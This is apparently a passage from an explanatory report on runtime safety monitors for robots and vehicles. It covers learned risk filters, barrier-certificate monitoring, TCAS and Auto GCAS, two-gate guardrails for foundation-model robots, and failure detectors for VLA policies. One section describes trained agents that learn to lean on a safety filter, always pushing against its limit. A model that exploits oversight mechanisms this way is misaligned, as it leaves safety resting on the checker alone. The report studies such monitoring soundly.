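A designer who has a backup can also build a filter without a formula for h. The filter simulates the backup from the current state and calculates how a small change in the current command would shift each point on the predicted path. It then limits the command so that the path stays allowable and ends in the backup set. This calculation works only if the backup's commands change smoothly with the state.

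### Accept, correct or replace

The designer of a robot arm that moves among obstacles may have no convenient formula for h and no simple backup to simulate. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) instead use a neural network to estimate the risk of each action. The robot's main policy stays fixed, and the filter receives each action just before the robot carries it out.

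The network produces two numbers. The *hard risk*, between 0 and 1, estimates the danger of a collision. The *soft cost* adds up less severe signs of trouble over the coming steps, such as being close to an obstacle and heading towards it. A robot that is near a wall but moving away from it therefore gets a lower soft cost than one moving towards it. Two copies of the network make each estimate, so the filter can also measure how much they disagree. The filter responds in three grades:

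- *Accept.* The action goes through if the robot is not moving towards the nearest obstacle or if the estimated risk is low.
- *Correct.* In the maze experiments, the filter looks for a better action when the hard risk reaches 0.4, or 0.3 if the soft cost is also high. A disagreement of 0.3 between the two copies has the same effect.
- *Replace.* If the hard risk is at least 0.5 and the obstacle is very close, a second network, the *recovery actor*, takes over.

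To correct an action, the filter draws 64 random alternatives near the agent's proposal and discards those that do not lower the hard risk. It improves the best four in eight small steps. The robot carries out the result only if it lowers the estimated hard risk by at least 0.0005. If no alternative qualifies, the robot carries out the agent's original action, even though the filter classified it as risky.

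Chen and Nan tested the filter in simulation on two mazes and two robot-arm tasks. They counted it as a collision when the robot came within a set distance of an obstacle.

| Task | Runs with a collision, without filter | With filter | Task success, without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7% | 29.0% | 94.0% | 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3% | 41.3% | 82.0% | 81.3% |
| Arm reaching past obstacles | 70% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
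| Arm carrying an object over a wall | 94.0% | 13.3% | 90.0% | 95.3% |

The filter can prevent task failures as well as collisions. In the wall task, the unfiltered arm sometimes pressed against the wall until time ran out. Across 150 attempts, the filter turned eight failures into successes and caused no new failures.

The result for the reaching task is doubtful. Chen and Nan report no collisions with the filter, but also an average closest distance of 13.2 millimetres, although anything within 20 millimetres counts as a collision. The two figures contradict each other if they are based on the same distance. The results for both arm tasks also rely on a single training run, so retraining the networks could change them.

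Correction and replacement worked better together than separately. In a separate test on the large maze, the collision rate was 63.3 percent without a filter, 46.3 percent with correction alone, 51.0 percent with replacement alone and 40.3 percent with both. In the wall task, adding correction to replacement raised the number of collision-free attempts from 108 to 130 out of 150. The recovery actor also took over less often, because earlier corrections kept the arm out of some of the most dangerous states.

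A plain switch performed much worse on the wall task. *Recovery RL*, an earlier method, hands control to a learned recovery policy when the estimated risk passes a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, only 6 percent of runs had a collision, but the arm never completed the task. At 0.8, it completed the task in 92 percent of runs but had a collision in 97.3 percent. The comparison is stronger evidence about this recovery policy than about switches in general, since Recovery RL replaces the agent's action entirely, while Chen and Nan's recovery actor adjusts it.

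A hand-written rule that scores nearby actions by distance and direction, with no learned risk estimate, also did fairly well in the mazes. Its collision rates were 39.0 and 50.3 percent, and in the large maze it had fewer collisions per run than the learned filter (7.6 against 10.6). So where the geometry is simple, learning the risk helps less than the comparison against using no filter suggests.

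### What a learned estimate loses

A control barrier function guarantees safety because its condition holds at every state in the set. A trained network may satisfy the condition at the states in its training data but violate it elsewhere.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen. The paper considers systems with random disturbances and uses a barrier B that runs in the opposite direction to h. B is never negative, is low where the system is safe, and is at least 1 outside the safe region. The expected value of B must never rise from one step to the next. If this holds everywhere, the probability of ever leaving the safe region is no greater than the starting value of B. A system that starts at B = 0.05 therefore has at least a 95 percent chance of staying inside indefinitely.

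The researchers trained a neural barrier and a neural controller for a simulated oscillator. They proved that at one state the barrier's value was at most 0.127 but its expected value one step later was at least 0.132, which is enough to invalidate the guarantee. The controller left the safe region in about 43 percent of a million simulated runs.

A valid barrier can fail if the machine or its surroundings change. In another simulation, Cao and colleagues started with a barrier they had proved valid, then added an extra push to the system after 100 steps. The barrier no longer satisfied its condition, although the system never left the safe region.

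Another problem is that a risk estimate that keeps learning during operation may gradually underestimate danger. Chen and Nan's filter intervenes in dangerous states and often prevents a collision, so the network then trains on dangerous states that ended well. They compare this to a difficulty in medical research, where doctors give more treatment to patients at high risk. If the treatment works, the records may make those patients look as if they were never in danger.

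The training method also makes the risk estimate depend on the filter. Chen and Nan train the network during operation to predict the risk assuming the filter continues to correct later actions. This is the right quantity while the filter is running, because the robot's safety then depends on the available corrections. But a low estimate does not establish that the agent would be safe without the filter.

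### Testing a barrier during the run

Cao and colleagues propose checking a learned barrier while the system operates. Their monitor needs no model of how the system moves. It watches whether B rises more than chance would explain, and collects the evidence in a single number, M, which starts each run at 1:

Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ × (1 + λₜ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ))

The method resembles a series of bets that the barrier value B will rise. The monitor sets the size of each bet, λₜ, before the next value of B is known. M then grows if B rises and shrinks if it falls. With λ at 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.12 increases M by 10 percent, and 32 such increases in a row would take M from 1 to just over 20. The monitor raises its bets when B has recently been rising consistently and stops betting when B has been trending downward. Each bet is capped at 1/B to keep M from going negative.

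If the barrier is valid, B does not rise on average, so no betting strategy can make M grow on average. *Ville's inequality* then limits the probability that M ever reaches 1/α to α. For a false-alarm bound of 5 percent, the monitor can raise an alarm when M reaches 20. The bound holds however often the monitor checks M, which is why the method is called *anytime-valid*. If an ordinary statistical test were repeated at every step, the probability of a false alarm would keep growing.

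The alarm threshold can also change during a run of at most K steps. At step t it is

a^(K − t) / α

The designer chooses a to set how tolerant the monitor is at the start. The table shows three settings for a run of 400 steps with α at 5 percent.

| a | Threshold at the start | Threshold at the end | Bound on false alarms over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1.01 | About 1,100 | 20 | 5% |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 5% |
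| About 0.9975 | About 7.4 | 20 | 13.6% |

A value above 1 helps if harmless fluctuations, such as a drone's wobble after take-off, are common early on. A value below 1 gives earlier alarms but weakens the bound. Cao and colleagues prove that if a fixed schedule ever sets the threshold below 1/α, the 5 percent guarantee fails for some possible patterns of evidence.

A false alarm in this sense is an alarm raised while the barrier is valid, whereas the false-alarm rate defined in the first section counts alarms in runs that would have succeeded. In the simulation with the extra push, the monitor raised an alarm in 47 percent of runs. Those alarms correctly showed that the barrier had failed, but no run became unsafe, so stopping the system each time would not have made it safer.

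### A test on a robot policy

Cao and colleagues also tested the monitor on π0.5, a VLA policy, in a robot simulator. The arm had to open a drawer, put a bowl on a plate or put a wine bottle on a rack. For each task, they trained a barrier on 20 normal runs. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace.

They then introduced six faults. Three rotated the arm's horizontal movements by 90, 137 or 180 degrees, and a fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with a dead zone that ignored small commands. The other two pushed the arm with a constant force of 10 or 25 newtons. They ran each task and fault from ten starting positions, for a total of 180 runs of up to 300 steps, or 15 seconds, each. When the monitor raised an alarm, the simulated robot stopped and locked its joints.

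With the stop, the arm left the workspace in 19 of the 180 runs, down from 83 without it. The monitor raised no false alarms in 30 fault-free runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 percent. Evaluating the barrier and updating the evidence took 0.43 milliseconds per step on average.

This test used the impatient setting, with α at 10 percent and a below 1, which raised the theoretical bound on false alarms from 10 percent to about 27 percent. With a at 1, which restores the 10 percent bound, the arm left the workspace in 40 runs. With the patient setting, it left in 65 runs, so most of the protection was lost. The bound also assumes a valid barrier, and nobody proved that barriers trained on 20 runs were valid, even without faults.

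In several combinations of task and fault, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, about two seconds, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. In the runs without a stop, when an alarm came before an exit, the median warning was 52 steps, or 2.6 seconds. That is ample time to lock the joints, but it might not be enough for a person to diagnose the fault.

Stopping the arm protects the surroundings but does not complete the task. Successful runs fell from 12 to 10 out of 180, and both losses came from the 10-newton push, which never drove the arm out of the workspace. The researchers then used data from three further runs to estimate how the faulty arm responded to commands, and adjusted later commands to compensate. Successes rose to 101 and unsafe runs fell to one. Most of the faults were constant rotations or pushes, which a simple adjustment can largely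 undo. A fault in how the policy processes the scene would be much harder to correct.

### Training an agent behind a filter

An agent trained while a filter corrects its actions may never learn to avoid dangerous ones. Suppose an agent controls the cart from earlier and earns a reward for getting close to the wall without hitting it. If it always commands full acceleration, the filter slows the cart and the agent still earns the reward. Every command above the filter's limit produces the same movement, so training doesn't favour gentler ones. Without the filter, the same agent would hit the wall at about 1.9 metres per second.

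Phan and colleagues observed this effect in 2019 in the pendulum experiment described earlier. The effect disappeared when the agents also learned from their rejected proposals.

In *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, Hamilton (2022) compared six training arrangements on a pendulum and simulated spacecraft docking. These included training without protection, penalising the agent when the safety mechanism intervened, and using the corrected action as training data. He tested both switches and barrier-based filters, and found that in some cases the agent had learned to depend on the mechanism.

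These experiments used small control problems, so they are weak evidence about large robot policies. The two 2026 studies above do not settle whether such policies become dependent on a filter, because neither trains a policy by trial and error behind one. Chen and Nan's policy never changes, so it cannot become dependent. Cao and colleagues adjust the robot's commands between runs, which reduced the number of runs with an alarm from 137 to 33.

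Dependence on the filter removes a layer of protection, even though it need not cause an accident if the filter is always on and always right. An agent that constantly pushes against the limit relies on the filter's model being accurate at every step. Developers can look for this dependence by testing the agent in simulation with the filter off, and by tracking how often and how far the filter changes its actions. If those corrections do not become rarer as training continues, the agent may be relying on the filter for safety.

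## Matching the response to the time left

A monitor's response to danger can range from a quiet warning to a forced manoeuvre. The table shows how long each response takes for a car travelling at 20 metres per second, the speed in the earlier braking example. The braking times exclude the delay before the brakes take hold.

| Response | Time it takes | Cost if unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| Notify a person | Several seconds to react, plus the time to carry out the action | Distraction, and less trust in the next warning |
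| Restrict speed or authority | 2.5 s to slow to 15 m/s, braking at 2 m/s² | Slower progress |
| Hand over control | A fraction of a second to another program, several seconds to a person | An interrupted task and an abrupt change of plan |
| Make a safe stop | 6.7 s and 67 m, braking at 3 m/s² | A lost journey and perhaps a blocked road |
| Force an emergency manoeuvre | 2.5 s and 25 m, braking at 8 m/s² | Possible injuries, or a collision from behind |

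The gentle stop has to begin about 42 metres before the last point where emergency braking would still be enough. At that distance the monitor's predictions are less reliable, so more of its interventions will be unnecessary. An unnecessary gentle stop is easier to accept than an unnecessary emergency stop, and emergency braking can wait until the danger is nearly certain. Slowing early can also shorten a later emergency stop, which takes only 14 metres if the car has already slowed to 15 metres per second.

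Each response should start early enough that, if it fails, the next one can still succeed. If a warning takes five seconds to produce a result, the monitor has to issue it at least five seconds before the last moment it can order braking in time.

### Advisories in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II) on airliners has two levels of warning. The European Union (2025) requires the current version or its successor, ACAS Xa, on turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kilograms or are allowed to carry more than 19 passengers. The rule exempts unmanned aircraft.

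TCAS II issues advisories but never controls the aircraft. A *traffic advisory* alerts the pilots that another aircraft is getting close, so they can look for it and prepare. The US regulator, the FAA, tells pilots not to manoeuvre on a traffic advisory alone. A *resolution advisory* gives them a vertical speed to fly or avoid.

The system decides when to issue each advisory by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed, which gives the approximate time to their closest approach. It makes a similar calculation for altitude. The regulator's 2011 booklet on TCAS II, available from the aviation safety library SKYbrary, lists the thresholds:

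| Altitude of own aircraft (feet) | Traffic advisory | Resolution advisory |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1,000 above ground | 20 s | None |
| 1,000 to 2,350 above ground | 25 s | 15 s |
| 2,350 to 5,000 | 30 s | 20 s |
| 5,000 to 10,000 | 40 s | 25 s |
| 10,000 to 20,000 | 45 s | 30 s |
| Above 20,000 | 48 s | 35 s |

Longer warning times protect more airspace but can also produce more unnecessary alerts.

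A threshold based only on time would miss some slow encounters, just as time to collision misses a car following too closely. Two aircraft half a nautical mile apart and closing at 20 knots are 90 seconds from meeting, so neither threshold would apply. TCAS II therefore also uses fixed distances. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, it can issue a resolution advisory when the other aircraft is within 0.55 nautical miles and close enough in altitude.

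The thresholds must allow time for the pilot to react as well as for the manoeuvre. The designers assume that the pilot responds to a first resolution advisory within five seconds, pulls up or pushes down at a quarter of g, and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the system later strengthens or reverses the advisory, they assume that the pilot responds within only 2.5 seconds and manoeuvres more sharply.

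Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, somewhere between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, and only one responds to the advisory. A pilot who starts to climb five seconds after the advisory gains about 460 feet by the closest approach, more than the system's target separation of 350 feet. A pilot who takes ten seconds gains only about 335 feet. The pilot can start as late as about 9.4 seconds after the advisory and still reach the target, which is roughly four seconds later than the designers assume.

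Near the ground, with a 15-second advisory, the same climb gains only about 210 feet against a target of 300. So the aircraft must already have some vertical separation, or the second one has to move as well. If both have TCAS II, their systems coordinate by data link so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

The system chooses the mildest advisory that should provide enough separation, and strengthens it if the other aircraft's movements make it inadequate. In practice, pilots ignored most of the initial advisories that told them to reverse a climb or descent. So when two equipped aircraft approach each other vertically but are still well separated, newer versions first tell the pilots to limit their vertical speed, which reinforces what they probably intended to do anyway.

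Another advisory, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant to climb or descend more slowly, but some pilots did the opposite. Version 7.1 replaced it with "level off, level off". Leveling off is sometimes a bigger change than safety requires, but the designers accepted this to make the instruction clear.

Better prediction can improve safety and convenience. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, a paper from the UN's civil aviation agency, reports simulations in which ACAS Xa reduced the probability of a near mid-air collision by about 20 percent compared with TCAS II and issued fewer unnecessary alerts.

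### When a person is too slow

The five-second allowance is for a trained pilot who has usually had a traffic advisory 10 to 15 seconds earlier. Even then, a slow or reluctant response can "significantly decrease or negate the protection afforded by TCAS", according to official guidance quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation. The guidance mentions a conflicting clearance from air traffic control and fear of later scrutiny by the regulator as reasons for reluctance.

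Many dangers on the road don't leave five seconds for a driver to respond. In the dry-road braking example, the car is 60 metres from an obstacle and the monitor has 1.35 seconds to order full braking. To give the driver five seconds first, it would have to issue the warning about 133 metres from the obstacle, or about 218 metres at 30 metres per second with the same brakes and delays. If the sensors only detect the obstacle when it is closer than that, the driver cannot count as a safeguard against hitting it. A warning might still help, but the car has to be able to brake without waiting for the driver to respond.

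The Safety Shell leaves even less time for a person. Its middle tier lasts only a second and a half if the plan stays the same. The system can use that time to compare plans it has already computed, but a driver who has been reading could do little more than look up.

As with machine delays, a typical response time is not enough to set the warning period. If the warning period equals the median time that drivers need, half of them will respond too late, and some people won't respond at all. The F-16 pilot in the 2016 incident, for example, was unconscious when he received spoken warnings and radio calls.

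Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the system first issues a *transition demand*, a signal for the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't, the car performs a *minimum-risk manoeuvre* and slows to a stop. If there is an imminent risk of collision, the car performs an emergency manoeuvre instead, because there is no time to wait for the driver. The handover works as a safety measure only if the system can keep driving safely while it waits. If the system has lost its view of the road, for example, a long handover period gives the driver more time but also prolongs the danger.

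Drones pose a similar problem because the pilot is on the ground and depends on a data link. *Detect-and-avoid* systems therefore try to keep a drone well clear of other aircraft, which means keeping it farther away than is needed just to avoid a collision. Their alerts typically have three levels. A preventive alert means the remote pilot should watch another aircraft. A corrective alert comes early enough for the pilot to agree a manoeuvre with air traffic control, while a warning alert means the pilot must manoeuvre at once. For the last step, ACAS Xu and ACAS sXu, which are related to ACAS Xa but designed for unmanned aircraft, can carry out their own resolution advisories automatically.

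Human operators are more useful when the machine can wait safely. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) describes drones that use language models to interpret clues while searching for a missing person. When a drone finds an object, it can do nothing, change its own search, ask the rest of the swarm for help or leave the decision to a human operator. A plan to enter prohibited airspace, for example, needs human approval.

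The language models' judgements are inconsistent enough to justify such a check. In one example, the missing cyclist was riding a red bike and the drone found a blue one. When asked twice whether the blue bike was relevant, the model answered yes once and no once. A hovering drone can usually wait while an operator looks at the picture, although its battery limits how long. If the drone were two seconds from hitting a tree, the operator would not have time to respond.

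### Why automatic ground collision avoidance acts late

The designers of Auto GCAS, the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system, deliberately made it wait rather than act as soon as it detects danger. Hobbs and colleagues report that its requirements were, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. Fighter pilots often fly close to the ground on purpose, and a system that kept pulling them up would make that impossible.

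The order also reflects the risk that pilots will turn off a system that annoys them. In a psychological study, one pilot indicated that a single false "fly-up", an automatic pull-up with no collision coming, would probably lead pilots to do this. Intervening too early can therefore reduce safety even if every pull-up is harmless, because the system can't prevent collisions once it is off.

The designers needed to know how late an automatic recovery had to start so that pilots would not find it a nuisance. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing of the recovery and how anxious they had felt. The designers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds of "time available", meaning the time left before the last possible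 recovery. If an automatic recovery started with less time than that, they did not count it as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

In the 2016 incident, the F-16 descended at an average of more than 900 feet per second, or about 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. That was enough time for an automatic system with a prepared manoeuvre, but it would be very little for a person who first had to understand the situation. The limit can be set this late because the backup responds quickly and predictably. An error of more than 1.5 seconds in the predicted recovery could use up the whole allowance, so the system also adds safety buffers around the terrain.

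Auto GCAS also has restrictions unrelated to timing. It must not start a recovery during landing, when the pilot means to reach the ground, or during aerial refuelling, when a sudden pull-up could cause a collision with the tanker. It also stays inactive if a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit, for example, could make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the off switch increased pilots' trust.

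If a system has several escape manoeuvres, it can wait until only one still works and then use that one. This gives the primary controller the most freedom but leaves no alternative if the last manoeuvre fails. A more cautious designer might have the system act while two still work.

A learned agent has no sense of comfort on which to base a limit like 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues suggest other ways to measure interference, including how long the backup is in control, how much it changes the agent's commands and how close to the safety boundary it acts. The designer still has to decide how much interference is acceptable.

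Some systems should act early rather than late. Hobbs and colleagues contrast Auto GCAS, which is used on fighter jets, with lift doors. If the doors reopen for no reason, passengers lose a few seconds and can always take the stairs, but doors that fail to detect a person can injure that person. A lift should therefore react to the slightest sign of an obstruction. An industrial robot that can pause without risk is more like the lift than the fighter jet.

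### When stopping is not safe

The ladder works only if its last steps bring the system to a safe state. Hanselaar and colleagues point out that a car with a simple fallback can drive only where stopping is acceptable, which makes motorway driving difficult. If the car's safety sensors report an object that isn't there, the fallback may even create danger by braking hard in moving traffic.

The monitor must check where a stop would end, as a level crossing shows. Suppose a 5-metre car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a crossing whose danger zone is 10 metres long. With a 0.4-second delay and full braking at 8 metres per second squared, the car travels 33 metres after an alarm before stopping. If the alarm comes when the car's front is between 18 and 33 metres from the zone, the car stops at least partly on the crossing.

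At 25 metres, for example, full braking leaves the front of the car 8 metres inside the zone. If the road beyond the crossing is clear, gentler braking is safer, because at 6.25 metres per second squared or less the car stops just beyond the crossing. If that road is blocked, the car has no good place to stop, and the monitor should have acted before the car got so close.

The crossing doesn't belong in the backup set, the region where a recovery may safely end. A designer can forbid the car to enter a crossing until it has room to stop on the other side. For motorways, the designer can give the car enough reserve sensing and steering to reach the hard shoulder. Both measures have to be in place before a fault occurs.

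Some machines cannot stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe fixed-wing aircraft that retreat to a safe holding circle and spacecraft that retreat to a safe orbit. In one example, a small spacecraft must stay at least a given distance from another. With the right position and velocity, it drifts around the other spacecraft in an ellipse twice as long as it is wide. It can wait safely on this ellipse if the narrow half-width is at least the required distance, and staying there uses no fuel in the idealised model.

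A small disturbance can push the spacecraft off such a path. Hobbs and colleagues therefore recommend a controller that brings it back, or a larger safe region around the path. Similarly, a car parked on a slope stays safe only as long as its brakes hold.

An instruction that is normally safe can be dangerous in some situations. TCAS II, which helps pilots avoid other aircraft, doesn't tell them to descend when they are below 1,100 feet above the ground, because the manoeuvre could cause a crash. Below about 1,000 feet, it gives no avoidance instructions (resolution advisories) at all. Warnings about the ground or sudden changes in the wind also take priority over its spoken alerts.

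### Two gates for robots run by foundation models

A home robot faces dangers that depend on meaning as well as motion. A filter that prevents collisions may not detect that handing someone a knife is dangerous, and a language model may recognize the danger but respond too slowly to stop a moving arm. In *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026) propose dividing the safety checks between two gates. Their proposal is for robots that use foundation models, large networks pretrained for many purposes, to perceive, plan or act.

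The *decision gate* checks plans before the robot carries them out. It can reject a plan to put a hot pan on a wooden surface, for example, and either request a new plan or ask the user what they meant. The *action gate* is a safety filter on motor commands. A separate monitoring layer supplies both gates with risk estimates.

The two gates can run in parallel at different speeds. Suppose the decision gate needs two seconds to assess a new situation and the action gate runs ten times a second. A child walking at 1 metre per second moves two metres before the decision gate finishes, but only 10 centimetres between checks by the action gate. Kim and colleagues therefore want the action gate to make cautious adjustments, such as slowing the robot, while the decision gate is still running.

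They illustrate this with a robot carrying a hot pan from the stove to a counter when a child walks towards its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children would reject the plan, and the robot would stop while still holding the pan. Stopping there would be dangerous, as it was for the car on the level crossing.

In their design, the monitoring layer represents the danger as a region around the child that the robot must stay out of. Its radius is 1 metre because the pan is hot, but would be 0.3 metres if a collision were the only concern. The decision gate lets the robot continue if the action gate can keep it out of that region. The robot then slows down, takes another route and puts the pan down farther from the child. If the action gate finds no safe path, the decision gate rejects the plan or requests help from a person.

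This coordination also keeps the gates' safety margins from adding up. If each gate applied its strictest rule separately, the robot might stop too often to finish its work. Kim and colleagues would give the decision to whichever gate can handle the danger most precisely.

The hot pan is hypothetical, and the paper does not test the design on a robot. The distances are illustrative, and someone would have to establish how much space a hot pan requires. The example also does not cover what the robot should do with the pan if nobody answers its request for help. The robot would need a safe place to put the pan down, chosen in advance, just as an aircraft needs a clear holding circle.

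Like any monitor, the gates cannot protect a child whom the sensors have missed. If the decision gate uses its own foundation model, that model may also have learned from much the same data as the robot's planner and make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and call for ways to measure how independent two models are. Until such measures exist, a second model's approval is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, even when the gate has plenty of time to decide.

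## Predicting failure without a model of the system

A robot putting a mug in a microwave can miss the handle, drop the mug or push it against a closed door. No practical equations predict these outcomes from camera images, so designers cannot compute a recoverable set as they can for a car or an aircraft. Researchers instead build failure detectors, which calculate a *failure score* at each step and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

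The score can come from the policy's internal activity, disagreement among the actions it might take, sudden changes of plan, a lack of visible progress, or a learned model that predicts the outcomes of the policy's actions. The score usually doesn't include an estimate of how much time is left to act.

### Reading the policy's activations

A neural network turns its input into an output through layers of intermediate numbers, called *activations*. *SAFE* (2025) takes the activations from the last layer of a VLA policy and finds that those from failing runs tend to lie in the same region, even when the tasks differ. In one run, they entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. The detector works as follows:

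1. The researchers collect runs on several tasks and label each one only as a success or a failure.
2. At each step, the detector combines the policy's last-layer activations into a single list of numbers.
3. A small network turns the list into a failure score. One version scores each step separately and adds up the results, while the other, an LSTM, has a memory and scores the whole sequence so far.
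4. The detector raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold, which can change during the run.

VLA policies succeed on 80 to 90 percent of familiar tasks but only 30 to 60 percent of unfamiliar ones, so a detector is most useful if it works on tasks it was not trained on. The tests therefore included tasks left out of the detector's training, such as three of the ten in LIBERO-10, a set of simulated multi-stage tabletop tasks. The results are given as *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give 50 percent.

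On the held-back tasks, the version that adds up its scores averaged 78 percent, against 74 for the best alternative, which measures how close the activations are to those in earlier runs. Most of this lead came from one simulator, where the figures were 85 and 71. With the π0-FAST policy, the alternative did better, at 85 percent against 80. The activations contain information about failure, but training a detector on them does not always work better than comparing them directly with earlier runs.

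### Disagreement among sampled actions

Many robot policies generate their actions partly at random, so they can produce different plans from the same image. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between these plans as a warning sign. Its detector, FIPER, needs no examples of failure, which can be dangerous or expensive to collect.

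Variance, the obvious measure of disagreement, can be misleading. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on either side, and five of its ten sampled plans go 10 centimetres to the left and five go 10 centimetres to the right. The policy has two clear options, yet the standard deviation is 10 centimetres. If the ten plans were spread evenly from 9 centimetres left to 9 centimetres right, the standard deviation would be only 5.7 centimetres, even though most of the plans might hit the obstacle.

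FIPER therefore uses *entropy*, which measures how many different options the samples cover. It sorts the sampled actions into bins and computes the entropy for each future step of the plan. With bins 2 centimetres wide, the first policy's samples fill two bins and have an entropy of 1 bit, while the second policy's samples fill ten and have about 3.3 bits.

FIPER also checks whether the robot's observations are unfamiliar. It passes them through a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to imitate the first on observations from successful runs. The imitation is less accurate on unfamiliar observations, so the gap between the two outputs measures novelty. FIPER sums entropy and novelty separately over a short window, because policies often cope with brief anomalies. It raises an alarm only if both totals exceed their thresholds.

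Römer and colleagues report that, in five simulated and real environments, FIPER was more accurate and gave earlier alarms than the methods they compared it with. Requiring both signs avoids alarms in new situations that the policy can handle, but it also means that FIPER can miss failures in which all the sampled plans agree on the same mistake.

Sampling many plans also takes time. In *VLA-FAIL*, Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026) tested FIPER's entropy score with 32 samples at each step and found this too slow to run in real time on a large VLA policy.

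### Changes of plan and lack of progress

A policy often plans further ahead than it acts. If it plans ten steps, carries out four and then plans again, the last six steps of the old plan cover the same period as the first six of the new one. Large differences between them suggest that the policy has no stable plan.

Sentinel, a system by Agia and colleagues, combines this check with a check on progress:

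1. The policy samples many plans at one moment and many more the next time it plans.
2. A score called STAC measures how much the two sets differ where they overlap, and accumulates the differences during the run.
3. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, examines video of the run and judges whether the task is progressing.

Sentinel needs the progress check because a robot that has stopped, or is carrying out the wrong instruction, may still have consistent plans. However, Römer and colleagues note that vision-language models are slow and detect errors only once they are visible, so this check gives no advance warning.

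The consistency score's accuracy varies greatly between policies. *SAFE* tested STAC alone on LIBERO-10's held-out tasks and reports a ROC-AUC of 85 percent with π0-FAST but 48 percent, no better than guessing, with a related policy, π0.

Seligmann and colleagues developed a check that needs less computation because it compares only the plans the policy would generate anyway. It divides the average gap between the plans' overlapping parts by how far the robot's hand moves in that period. A gap of 1 centimetre therefore counts for much more during a careful 2-centimetre insertion than during a 40-centimetre swing. Because a good policy sometimes changes its plan, the check smooths the result, giving each new value a weight of one tenth. This smoothing delays detection. If the gap suddenly rises from zero to a constant level, the smoothed score needs seven new plans to reach half that level.

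VLA-FAIL combines this check with a measure of how unusual the policy's last-layer activations are compared with its training data, and raises an alarm if either score is too high. The two checks together added 1 to 3 milliseconds to each planning step. The consistency check worked well when the robot moved jerkily, and the activation check worked well when the robot kept retrying the same action or fell back on a default movement. Both can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores its instruction.

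### Predicting what an action leads to

In a long task, whether an image indicates failure can depend on when it appears. An object resting on a table is normal before the robot tries to lift it, but afterwards it suggests a missed grasp. A detector therefore needs to relate what the robot sees to what it has been trying to do.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, use a *world model*, in this case a network that predicts how a scene will change after given actions. It predicts a compact description of the scene instead of a full image. At each planning step, Foresight does the following:

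1. It gives the world model the last eight camera frames and the actions the policy is about to carry out.
2. The world model predicts a description of the scene that should follow.
3. A second network reads this prediction together with all the earlier ones and produces a failure score between 0 and 1.
4. Foresight raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold that varies during the run.

CheckVLA, described in the first section, directly compares predicted and actual images. Foresight's second network instead learns which sequences of predictions end in failure, using only the final outcome of each training run.

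The researchers tested it on simulated tasks of increasing length. They also report *balanced accuracy*, which averages the share of failures detected and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Guessing gives 0.5 on both measures in the table.

| Tasks | Average steps in a successful run | Foresight, ROC-AUC | Foresight, balanced accuracy | SAFE (LSTM), ROC-AUC | SAFE (LSTM), balanced accuracy |
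|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Long (the LIBERO-10 tasks) | 253 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| ManiSkill-Long (e.g. stacking six cubes) | 1,484 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K (e.g. cooking hot dogs) | 8,557 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Accuracy fell for both detectors as tasks got longer, but it fell less for Foresight. The balanced accuracies are somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the false-alarm limit that gave each method its best result in cross-validation.

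Foresight does not need access to the policy's activations, so the same detector can monitor different policies, but only if its training runs include the kinds of behaviour those policies show. On a real robot, a detector trained on runs of the policy π0.5 had a ROC-AUC of 0.94 on another policy, ACT, while one trained on ACT had a ROC-AUC of 0.56 on π0.5. Zhang and colleagues suggest that π0.5 sometimes recovers from mistakes, for example by going back for a toy it missed, and that the detector trained on ACT classifies this as failure because its training runs rarely included it.

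Each check takes about 184 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics processor. This fits between plans for a policy that carries out 16 steps before planning again, but it still reduces the time-to-act. Zhang and colleagues show examples of alarms before the end of a run, including a run in which the robot dropped a book partway through, but they give no average lead time.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

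A failure score has no natural unit, so a designer cannot tell from the number alone whether 0.4 is dangerous. *Conformal calibration* uses past successful runs to set a threshold that keeps the detector's false alarm rate at or below a chosen limit.

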